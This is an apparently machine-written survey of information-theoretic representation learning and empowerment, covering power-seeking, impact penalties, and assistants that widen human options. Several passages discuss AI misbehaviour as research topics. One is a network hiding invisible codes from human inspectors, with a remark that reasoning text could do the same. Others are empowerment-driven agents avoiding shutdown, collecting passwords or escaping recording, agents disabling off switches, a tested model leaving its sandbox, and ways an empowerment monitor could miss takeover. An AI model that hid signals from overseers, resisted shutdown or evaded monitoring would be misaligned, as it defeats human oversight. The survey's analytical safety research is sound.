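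Some researchers still defend the information-theoretic account. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) start from a variational lower bound and derive two training schemes that cover a range of existing methods. They argue that design features that look like practical tricks follow from the objective. This may well explain why a given method needs those features, but it doesn't explain why encoders with identical information differ so much in usefulness.

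According to a popular account from 2020, contrastive learning places views of the same image close together and spreads different images out evenly. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, prove that a representation can have both properties perfectly and still be no better than guessing. For example, four photographs could be evenly spaced around a circle in the order cat, dog, cat, dog, with every view of a photograph at the same point. The average cat and the average dog would then both lie at the centre of the circle, so a classifier that compares a photograph with the two averages could not tell cats from dogs.

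Zhang and colleagues argue that an encoder can group images of the same class because views of different images overlap. Two cars may look different, but close crops of their tyres look much the same. An encoder that places each crop near its own car therefore also places the two cars near each other. Cropping or distorting images too aggressively harms the representation because views of different classes start to overlap as well.

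Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, work out exactly what is preserved by an idealised method that makes two views agree as closely as possible while keeping its r outputs uncorrelated and equally variable. The best solution keeps the r features that are most stable from one view to the other. A later task survives to the extent that these features can express it.

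Their example is a model trained on faces with randomly altered colours, which may retain whether a person is smiling but not their hair colour. Suppose that smiling and dark hair are independent, that each applies to half the faces, and that the model can store one feature. If two views of a face agree about the smile 95% of the time and about the hair 60% of the time, the correlations (agreement minus disagreement) are 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model keeps the smile, which has the higher correlation, and drops hair colour entirely. Nobody can later use the representation to sort the faces by hair colour, however many labels they collect. The designer's choice of views therefore determines which tasks the representation can be used for, perhaps without the designer noticing.

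### What an agent's representation can leave out

For an agent, the obvious views are its states at successive moments, and its actions can enter the objective too. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which objectives keep everything that an optimal policy needs. They count a representation as sufficient if it merges two states only when every action is worth the same in both, given optimal behaviour afterwards. Writing Z for the representation of a state and A for an action, they compared three objectives:

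| Objective | Formula | What it rewards | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward information | I(Zₜ₊₁;Zₜ,Aₜ) | Predicting the next state from the present state and action | Yes, if rewards depend only on the state |
| State-only information | I(Zₜ₊ₖ;Zₜ) | Predicting a later state from the present state alone | No |
| Inverse information | I(Aₜ;Zₜ₊ₖ\|Zₜ) | Working out the action from the states before and after it | No |

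A variant of their counterexample shows how state-only information fails. An agent starts in a red room or a blue room, each with two buttons. In the red room, the left button leads to a room with a prize and the right button leads to an empty room. In the blue room, the buttons are swapped. After visiting the prize room or the empty room, the agent returns to the red or blue room with equal probability. The agent presses buttons at random while collecting data, so it spends a quarter of its time in each room.

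If the representation distinguishes all four rooms, the next room has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the present room leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the state-only information is 1 bit. If the representation instead merges red and blue into a single "button room", the agent is there half the time, and the entropy of the next room falls to 1.5 bits. From the button room, the next room is equally likely to be prize or empty (1 bit of uncertainty), and from either of those it is certain to be the button room (0 bits), so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The state-only information is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, the same as before.

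The objective therefore doesn't reward keeping the colours apart, and an agent that can't tell red from blue gets the prize only half the time. Forward information does penalise merging them. With all four rooms distinct, the room and the button together leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the forward information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits, and merging the colours reduces it to 1 bit. In the original counterexample, Rakelly and colleagues likewise found that the merged representation reduced the return from 1.0 to 0.5.

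A representation that maximises inverse information can omit whatever the agent doesn't control. A self-driving car doesn't control a traffic light, so its representation may leave out the light's colour, and the car may then drive through on red. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve this, because two states with the same immediate reward can require different actions.

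Rakelly and colleagues checked these results in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 random moves, froze it and then trained an agent that used it. The inverse-information representation encoded the fruit's position poorly, and its agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. One action sets the gripper, so its current position doesn't predict its later one, and the state-only representation could be used to predict whether the gripper was open only at about chance level. Forward information worked in both games. When the researchers put randomly coloured circles in the background, the gap between forward information and the failing objectives widened.

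Maximising forward information means retaining everything predictable, relevant or not. Rakelly and colleagues warn that a network of limited size might use its capacity on a moving background and fail to represent the fruit. The guarantee also fails if rewards depend on the action itself. For example, a lamp might light at random to show which of two buttons gives a reward at that moment. The lamp doesn't help predict the next state, so the representation may drop it, even though the agent needs it to choose the right button. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) later included actions by making the method's predictions depend on the agent's future actions.

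### Information that a reader cannot use

A representation can also keep all the information in its input and still be useless. An encrypted copy of a document is an extreme case. It only relabels the original, so it keeps all the information, but a reader without the key can't learn anything from it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. Each rule f assigns probabilities to the values of Y, either after seeing X or with no input at all, written ∅. The remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best available rule,

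H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

and usable information is the improvement that X makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, it resembles the best value that Barber and Agakov's bound can reach with a limited decoder. The effect of the decoder's limits, which counted there as an error in the estimate, is now part of what is being measured. In the earlier example of two binary digits that jointly encode a coin toss, the usable information is 0 bits for an observer who weighs the digits separately and 1 bit for one who compares them. Van den Oord and colleagues found a smaller difference in their speech representation, where a classifier with one hidden layer identified 72.5% of the speech sounds and a linear classifier identified 64.6%.

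Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. For example, decrypting a message raises its usable information from almost nothing to that of the plain text. Usable information also depends on direction, because computing a code from a message can be easy even when recovering the message from the code is hard. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if V is simple enough, which avoids some of the difficulty of estimating mutual information.

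This repairs the infomax argument, but the objective "keep as much usable information as possible" rules out the encrypted copy only after someone has specified who the user is and what that user can compute.

### Hidden signals and human inspection

A representation may be trained for another network to use. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studies CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, here aerial photographs and street maps. The system trains one network to turn photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. The maps have to look like real maps, and translating a photograph into a map and back has to reproduce the original. The second requirement is in effect an information objective, because a low reconstruction error guarantees that the map retains information about the photograph.

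The designers hoped that the map would carry this information in its streets and buildings. But the same map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in details such as roof colour or the position of trees. Chu and colleagues noticed that the system reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that roof as plain grey. When they amplified the map's contrast, a fine-grained signal appeared in areas that had looked empty. The first network had learned to encode the missing details in the map as variations too faint to see, and the second had learned to decode them.

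Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was not in the shapes a person sees on the map. The researchers could also make the second network produce a photograph of their choosing by adding an invisible signal to almost any map.

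The map contained a great deal of information about the roof that the second network could use but a person could not, because nothing in the objective rewarded making it readable to people. Someone who inspects such a map to find out what the system knows about a neighbourhood will see an accurate map and draw the wrong conclusion. The same caution applies to any intermediate output that people can read but that training shapes for another network. Reasoning text, for example, could carry a private code.

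A better check is to alter the map and see how the next network responds. If a change that no person would notice affects that network's output, the network is using information the person can't see. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the leftover details, so that the system doesn't have to hide them in the picture. That might leave a cleaner map, but the extra channel would also need interpreting. Compression exposed the signal in this case because the signal was faint and fine-grained. A code that relied on visible choices, such as which of two equally plausible greens to use for a park, could survive compression and look ordinary.

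## An agent's own empowerment, as a drive and as a danger

A representation holds information that has passed from the world into a network. An agent also sends information the other way, because its actions affect what its sensors later register. Empowerment measures how much it could send. Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, to the sensor reading after the last one, Sₜ₊ₙ:

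empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

The situation at time t determines the channel, so each situation has its own empowerment value. Empowerment is zero if the agent's choice of sequence makes no difference to the reading, and highest if every sequence leads to a different reading.

The maximum matters because empowerment is meant to capture what the agent could do, which may differ from what it does. If an agent always stands still beside an open door, the mutual information between its actions and its later position is zero, even though it could walk out at any time. Mutual information can also understate the agent's options when it acts at random. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If it picks actions at random, the mutual information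 is h(0.01) = 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can choose to bring about either state.

### Empowerment on a grid

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays where it is, and its sensor reports its position. Since every move succeeds, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so two steps give 13 cells and an empowerment of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In a corner, where walls block two of the four directions, it can reach only 6 cells in two steps and its empowerment falls to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment will leave the corner.

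Objects can raise or lower an agent's empowerment. With five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. That increase disappears if the sensor detects only the agent's position, because empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. Whether the box attracts the agent therefore depends on the choice of sensor.

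Jung and colleagues found a similar effect in a standard test problem where a taxi carries a passenger between four stops on a small grid. Empowerment is higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It also rises where a designer would put rewards, which is near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is on board, near the destination. It rises there because the taxi has an additional way to change the state.

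### Computing the capacity

The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which requires the probability of each outcome s′ after each action sequence a:

1. Give every sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes differ from the average, d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], where p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all sequences.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
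4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d(a) stops changing. That average is the capacity.

For the agent with 100 actions, d is log₂(1/0.99) = 0.014 bits for each of the 99 equivalent actions and log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits for the last one. After one round, the 99 actions together have a probability of one half and the last action has the other half, which gives the capacity of 1 bit. The calculation takes more rounds in noisy environments.

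The algorithm lists every action sequence, and Jung and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of sequences. Five actions over ten steps make 9.8 million sequences, so a single round would take about 95 trillion comparisons. The algorithm also requires known transition probabilities, so Jung and colleagues had the agent learn them from experience, and they used random samples to handle continuous states. In several control problems, such as balancing a pole, agents that simply moved towards higher empowerment behaved much like agents with a purpose-built reward.

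Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both the list and the transition probabilities. They apply Barber and Agakov's lower bound, with a decoder q that looks at the states before and after and guesses which actions the agent took:

I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log₂ q(A|s,S′)].

Training alternates between the decoder and the source, the distribution from which the agent draws its action sequences. On the open grid with two steps, there are 25 sequences, so a uniform source has an entropy of log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. If the agent ends up one cell up and one to the right, the two moves could have come in either order, so the decoder gives each order a probability of 1/2. If the agent is back where it started, five sequences fit, and each gets 1/5. The average loss is 1.10 bits, which leaves 3.54 bits of mutual information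 between the sequence and the final position.

The next step makes each sequence's probability proportional to the probability that the decoder would identify it correctly. Two moves up gets a weight of 1 because no other sequence ends in the same cell, while each of the five sequences that end in the starting cell gets 1/5. The weights of the sequences ending in each cell add up to 1, so all 13 cells become equally likely and the bound reaches the true value of 3.70 bits.

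For images and long sequences, Mohamed and Rezende use neural networks for the decoder and the source, and train another network to output a state's empowerment directly. The method needs only examples of what happened after the agent acted. They report that the resulting behaviour matched that of the exact calculation where they could compare the two. They use the source only to compute a state's empowerment. The agent chooses its actions by ordinary reinforcement learning with empowerment as the reward, so it heads for states from which it could do many different things.

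### The resemblance to power-seeking

When Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment, they drew on the struggle for dominance among animals and on the way people and states strive for money and control. They wrote that a good rule of thumb for someone who doesn't know what to do is to choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". Empowerment was their version of this rule for any agent with sensors and actuators. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a theoretical paper on practical approximations to an idealised agent, also adopts empowerment as a reward that drives the agent towards "high-control states".

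Self-preservation follows from the definition of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Empowerment is then zero, so an agent that maximises it will avoid predators without any explicit instruction to survive. But a machine that is switched off also has zero empowerment, so the same drive gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. The drive also gives it a reason to collect keys, tools and passwords, and to prevent people from restricting what it can do.

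AI safety researchers often use a different definition of power, which Turner, Smith and colleagues published in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

The average is over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution. V*_R(s) is the total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step, that the best policy would collect from s. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it.

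The two measures often agree. Suppose the agent on the grid is rewarded only for the cell it occupies after two steps, and each cell's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). An agent that knows the values can therefore expect 13/14, or about 0.93, from open ground, where it can reach 13 cells, and 6/7, or about 0.86, from the corner, where it can reach 6. Both measures rank open ground above the corner.

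Empowerment and Turner's definition of power differ when some outcomes matter more than others, because Turner's definition depends on a chosen distribution of goals and empowerment does not. If every goal in that distribution depends on the contents of a safe, an agent that can open the safe has more power than one that can reach 13 empty cells, even though it has less empowerment.

Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. Power there is a means to some other goal, so an agent that wants what is in the safe will take the key, open the safe and stop. An agent that maximises empowerment has options as its goal, so it has no such stopping point. In practice, its planning horizon limits it. Five-step empowerment takes no account of a door ten moves away, and Mohamed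 and Rezende note that their agent is curious only about what it can reach within its planning horizon. The drive is thus fairly harmless in a small grid with a horizon of a few steps, but this is weak evidence that it would be harmless in a capable system that plans over months.

Agents can also be rewarded for influencing other agents. Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained groups of agents on games in which selfish play ruins a shared resource. Each agent earned a reward when its action changed what another agent was likely to do, compared with the average over the other actions it might have taken. Averaged over time, this reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. It made the agents cooperate better. But if one of them were a person, an agent would earn the same reward for informing that person as for deceiving or threatening them.

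### Measuring language-model agents

A quantity that resembles power could also be useful for evaluation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose it as a measure of general ability that does not need hand-written tasks. They don't compute the capacity. Their measure is effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and future states under the behaviour it actually follows:

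effective empowerment = average over visited states sₜ of I(aₜ; s*|sₜ),

where s* is the state a random number of steps later, with near futures more likely than distant ones. A theorem suggests why this might track ability. If rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward.

The estimator learns from logs of what the agent saw and did. A language model first turns each text into a vector, so that descriptions of the same situation are close together. One InfoNCE critic then learns to identify the true later observation given the present observation and the action, and another learns to do so given the present observation alone. The difference between their scores estimates what the action contributes. Because this estimate is a difference between two lower bounds, it is not a bound, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that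 some bias can remain.

They first tested the method on a text version of a grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could compute the true values by counting. The rank correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. Counting treats each new wording as a new state, so when they paraphrased the grid descriptions, its typical error was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for their estimator. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting reduced the agent's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. It also lowered the agent's reward.

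The more realistic tests gave mixed results. Song and colleagues ran four models on four kinds of site in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites, and compared effective empowerment with a reward that is higher for faster success. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three kinds of site, though each figure rests on only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. With all sites pooled, the correlation fell to 0.39, which was still higher than the −0.04 to 0.16 for simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

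On τ-bench, where agents handle customer service requests by calling software tools, empowerment rose with model size as expected on airline tasks, with 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits for three sizes of Qwen2.5. On retail tasks, which the models almost always failed, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool call, and each kind produced its own error message, so their actions were informative about which error came next.

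Another case in which empowerment was a misleading measure of ability is more relevant to safety. Qwen did badly on the copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment. Song and colleagues found that in 40% of its runs it had left the test environment for external websites, such as the real Reddit. Its high score would therefore have been useful to someone checking whether an agent was going where it shouldn't.

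Song and colleagues tested this second use. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094, although nothing in the benchmark rewarded logging in. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The true value cannot be negative, so the −0.094 also gives an idea of the estimator's error, which is not small compared with the effect.

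A monitor of this kind would miss some dangerous behavior even if its estimates were perfect. Effective empowerment cannot exceed H(aₜ|sₜ), the uncertainty about the agent's action given the current state. If an agent entered the right password every time it reached the login page, its action would be fully predictable from the page, and the score would be zero. GPT-4o's logins stood out partly because it sometimes failed. An agent that took over a system by the same reliable route in every run could score very low, unless the analyst pooled its logs with those of agents that behave differently. Capacity would reveal the danger, since it depends on what the agent could do, but it is much harder to compute for agents that act through text. Song and colleagues also warn that one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones, and that their measure misses influence over other agents'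 beliefs and decisions. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones.

### Penalising influence

If maximising empowerment makes an agent seek control, minimising it might make the agent cautious. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers this as a remedy for side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path, and designers cannot list every such hazard in advance. The section "Penalize Influence" suggests keeping the agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it does not intend to use the water there. Subtracting a multiple of the agent's empowerment from its reward would discourage this without a specific rule about water or electronics.

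"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalizing an agent's empowerment to limit side effects, but adds that this would not quite work as stated, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how much impact it has. For example, an agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes has at most 1 bit of empowerment, the same as if the button only switched off a desk lamp, because it has only two options in either case.

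The opposite error occurs when a bystander writes down everything the agent does. The notes then distinguish all the agent's action sequences, and empowerment is at its maximum even if the agent has no other effect on the world. On the grid with two steps, the notes tell "up, then right" from "right, then up", although both lead to the same cell. All 25 sequences now have different outcomes:

| Situation | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
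|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Open ground, with a bystander who notes every attempted move | 25 | 4.64 |
| Corner, with the same bystander | 25 | 4.64 |
| A button that cuts power to a million homes | 2 | 1.00 |

An agent with a penalty on empowerment would rather stand at the button than walk on open ground. When the bystander is present, the penalty no longer differs between open ground and the corner. Worse, the agent could reduce its penalty by getting away from the bystander or taking away the notebook. People who supervise AI systems rely on records of what the systems do, so a penalty that increases when the agent's actions are recorded works against supervision. Designers could leave the records out of the state used to compute empowerment, but then they would have to decide which effects count.

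Amodei and colleagues mention a third problem. A robot next to an intact vase can break it or leave it alone. Breaking the vase removes that choice and lowers the robot's empowerment, so a penalty on empowerment gives the robot a reason to break it. They still find empowerment somewhat encouraging, because it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence. They leave the search for a more precise variant to future research.

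### Counting which options disappear

Rewarding empowerment instead might protect the vase, since breaking things usually removes options, but *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) objects that such an agent would interfere with other people. In the paper's example, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, no state that contains the dish can be reached, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

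Another possibility is to penalise only the empowerment the agent loses compared with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues reply that this would miss some side effects, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach and not on which ones. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase smashes at the end of the belt. The agent can no longer reach states with an intact vase, but it can still reach states with uneaten sushi. Its empowerment could be the same as if it had done nothing, and then it would not be penalised for destroying the vase.

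Their own measure, relative reachability, checks the states one by one:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′;x) − R(s;x), 0).

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline (the state that would have resulted from inaction), and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s;x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if it can never reach it, and in the discounted version it shrinks with the number of steps. Suppose there are 100 states, and swapping the sushi for the vase makes 10 of them permanently unreachable and 10 others newly reachable. If reachability is either 0 or 1, the change in empowerment is zero, but the penalty is 10/100 = 0.1 because gains do not cancel losses in the penalty.

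Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2019, replaces states with goals. It takes a set of auxiliary reward functions and averages how much the agent's action changes the best score it could achieve on each:

d = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|.

This penalty is close to a change in power as Turner later defined it, except that it uses absolute values, so it penalises gains as well as losses, and a gain on one goal cannot offset a loss on another. Relative reachability does not penalise an agent for walking up to the button that controls the electricity to a million homes, because doing so destroys nothing. Attainable utility can penalise it if some of the auxiliary goals depend on whether the homes have electricity.

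The difference showed up when Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent the option of disabling its off switch. With complete inaction from the start as the baseline, both measures let the agent disable the switch when they penalised only losses, but not when they penalised any change. Penalising only losses failed because disabling an off switch mostly adds to what an agent can do. However, penalising gains can also stop the agent from making changes that people want.

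The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. In one test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline was complete inaction, in which the vase breaks, the agent could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action only with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, both measures led to the desired behaviour in the three small grid worlds where they tested it. But doing nothing isn't always safe. At almost any moment on a winding road, doing nothing would crash a car, so an agent driving it would get no extra penalty for spilling coffee inside.

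Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. The formula also gives every state the same weight, whether it differs from another by a moved chair or by a city without electricity. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights learned from human feedback.

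## A human's empowerment as an assistant's objective

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to compete with people for control. But the same formula can measure how much control a person has, and designers can train an assistant to increase that instead.

The case for such an assistant starts from the fact that designers can't write out a person's goals in full, and an assistant that infers them from behaviour may get them wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. The robot misreads the person's movements and opens only B.

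The next premise is that control helps with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that optimal agents tend to seek power, but here the person gains the power. The last premise is that an assistant can measure control without knowing the goal. In the example, A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so the robot opens B and C. The person can now go through C, which was their goal, although the robot never inferred it.

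The claim about control is the weakest of these because it is about most goals and may be false for a particular person's goal. People also give up some options by using others. Going through C may mean not going through B, and an assistant that only counts options has no reason to want the person to go through either.

### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted general rules for robots that work among people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. To follow them, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning people still dispute in court. Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity:

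| Quantity | From | To | Rough counterpart in Asimov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's sensors | Protect humans |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's sensors | Obey humans |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors | Preserve itself |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way, but the robot can safely stand in the beam and interrupt it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does this, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. Blocking the beam increases the person's empowerment only if the person is close enough to walk past it within the time horizon.

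Transfer empowerment rewards the robot for staying where the person can influence it and for responding consistently. It doesn't matter which response goes with which gesture, because relabelling leaves the capacity unchanged. A robot that always turned left at a signal to turn right would therefore score as well as one that obeyed. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn the robot's responses and use them as a simple command language.

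The three quantities can conflict. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Transfer empowerment is higher at the edge of that zone because the person can stop the robot by stepping forward, but this also lowers the robot's own empowerment. How the robot treats its off switch therefore depends on how designers weight the two. A strict order of priority like Asimov's would not work well, because some action nearly always raises human empowerment slightly, so the robot would never act on the other two quantities. A computer game used a weighted sum instead. When enemies threatened both the player and a companion character, the companion first saved itself, since the player could survive a hit, and then rescued the player.

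Salge and Polani do not claim that these quantities are a complete ethics, and they regard the time horizon as a critical limitation. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet, but it would treat an environmental law only as a restriction on what people can do.

### Cannell's case for more capable systems

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Cannell claims that at least one of these statements must be true:

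1. It is false that agents with most goals will seek empowerment in realistic environments.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between altruistic and selfish AGI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

He finds the first three implausible because approximating empowerment should be useful if it helps with nearly every goal, and because an AGI will need models of itself and others to predict the world. That leaves the fourth. A selfish AGI would predict possible futures, locate itself in them, estimate its own empowerment and act to increase it. An altruistic one would do the same for people instead of itself. Most technical objections to the altruistic version, such as that empowerment is too hard to compute, therefore apply to the selfish version too. On this argument, anyone who believes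 that a power-seeking AGI is possible should also believe that a human-empowering one is possible.

Cannell also argues that, over the long term, the values that differ most from a desire for empowerment are the ones most likely to change as people change, so building them into a powerful system could be disastrous. A system that instead gave people health, wealth, knowledge and influence would leave them free to change their minds. The "almost" in the title allows for exceptions, chiefly sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of love and altruism.

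The argument gives reasonable support for the claim that human-empowering AGI is about as feasible as self-empowering AGI, but weaker support for the claim that it would serve people well. An assistant without knowledge of a person's goal can't determine when more control has stopped being useful to them, whereas an AI that seeks power for a known goal can use that power once it has enough. The assistant must also work out which events in the world are a person's actions, while it has direct access to its own. Designers also have to decide whose empowerment counts, because helping one person can disempower another, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows.

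Cannell acknowledges a different problem, which is that people could not tell an altruistic AGI from a selfish one by its words and deeds alone. If so, it would be hard to verify that an AGI's objective is a human's empowerment rather than its own, even though swapping one for the other is a small change.

### Learning to widen a person's options

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that adds a person's empowerment to an ordinary reward:

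reward = general reward + c × human empowerment.

The general reward covers requirements that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment. They first tested this on a grid where blocks hem in a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. It estimates empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks in 1,000 sampled trajectories. These are the results when the person starts in the centre with a block on each side:

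| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment avoided this failure but took longer, because it also opened paths the person didn't need. Inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

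Counting final states doesn't work when states are continuous, so Du and colleagues use the variance of the final states over random trajectories instead. Variance is quick to compute but can rank situations differently from mutual information. Suppose one person can reach positions 0 and 10, and another can reach positions 1 to 8. If every position is equally likely, the first person has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of empowerment, and the second has a variance of 5.25 and 3 bits. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control, so Du and colleagues assume that noise is weak and the same everywhere.

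They tested this version on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" could override the player's controls. It earned a reward for landing at the right place but was not told where that was, so it relied on the player's last 20 inputs. With this reward alone, players landed successfully 17% of the time. When the copilot also earned a small bonus for variance, the success rate rose to 33% (p < 0.0001). The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

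The players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. A landed craft can't go anywhere, so a bonus based on the places it could still reach favours staying in the air.

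Cannell cites work by Franzmeyer and colleagues as an early test of his idea. They rewarded an assistant for increasing the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In a deterministic world, this number is closely related to the leader's empowerment. The assistant learned to open a door for the leader without knowing what the leader wanted. In a second test, a large reward was at the end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant with a long planning horizon moved aside to let the leader through. An assistant with a short horizon blocked the way, because the leader would have had fewer choices over the next few steps inside the tunnel. In a game of tag, assistants trained to maximise the leader's choices protected it better than assistants trained directly on the task. Cannell attributes this to more frequent feedback.

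### Effective empowerment

Random trajectories include many things a person would never do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure what the person's actual choices accomplish while the assistant is at work. Their objective is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time:

E [ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s* | sₜ) ].

The symbols mean the same as for language-model agents, except that aₜ is now the person's action. The discount factor γ also sets how far ahead s* lies, about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Because the formula sums over time, the assistant has a reason to act now so that the person's actions will have more effect later.

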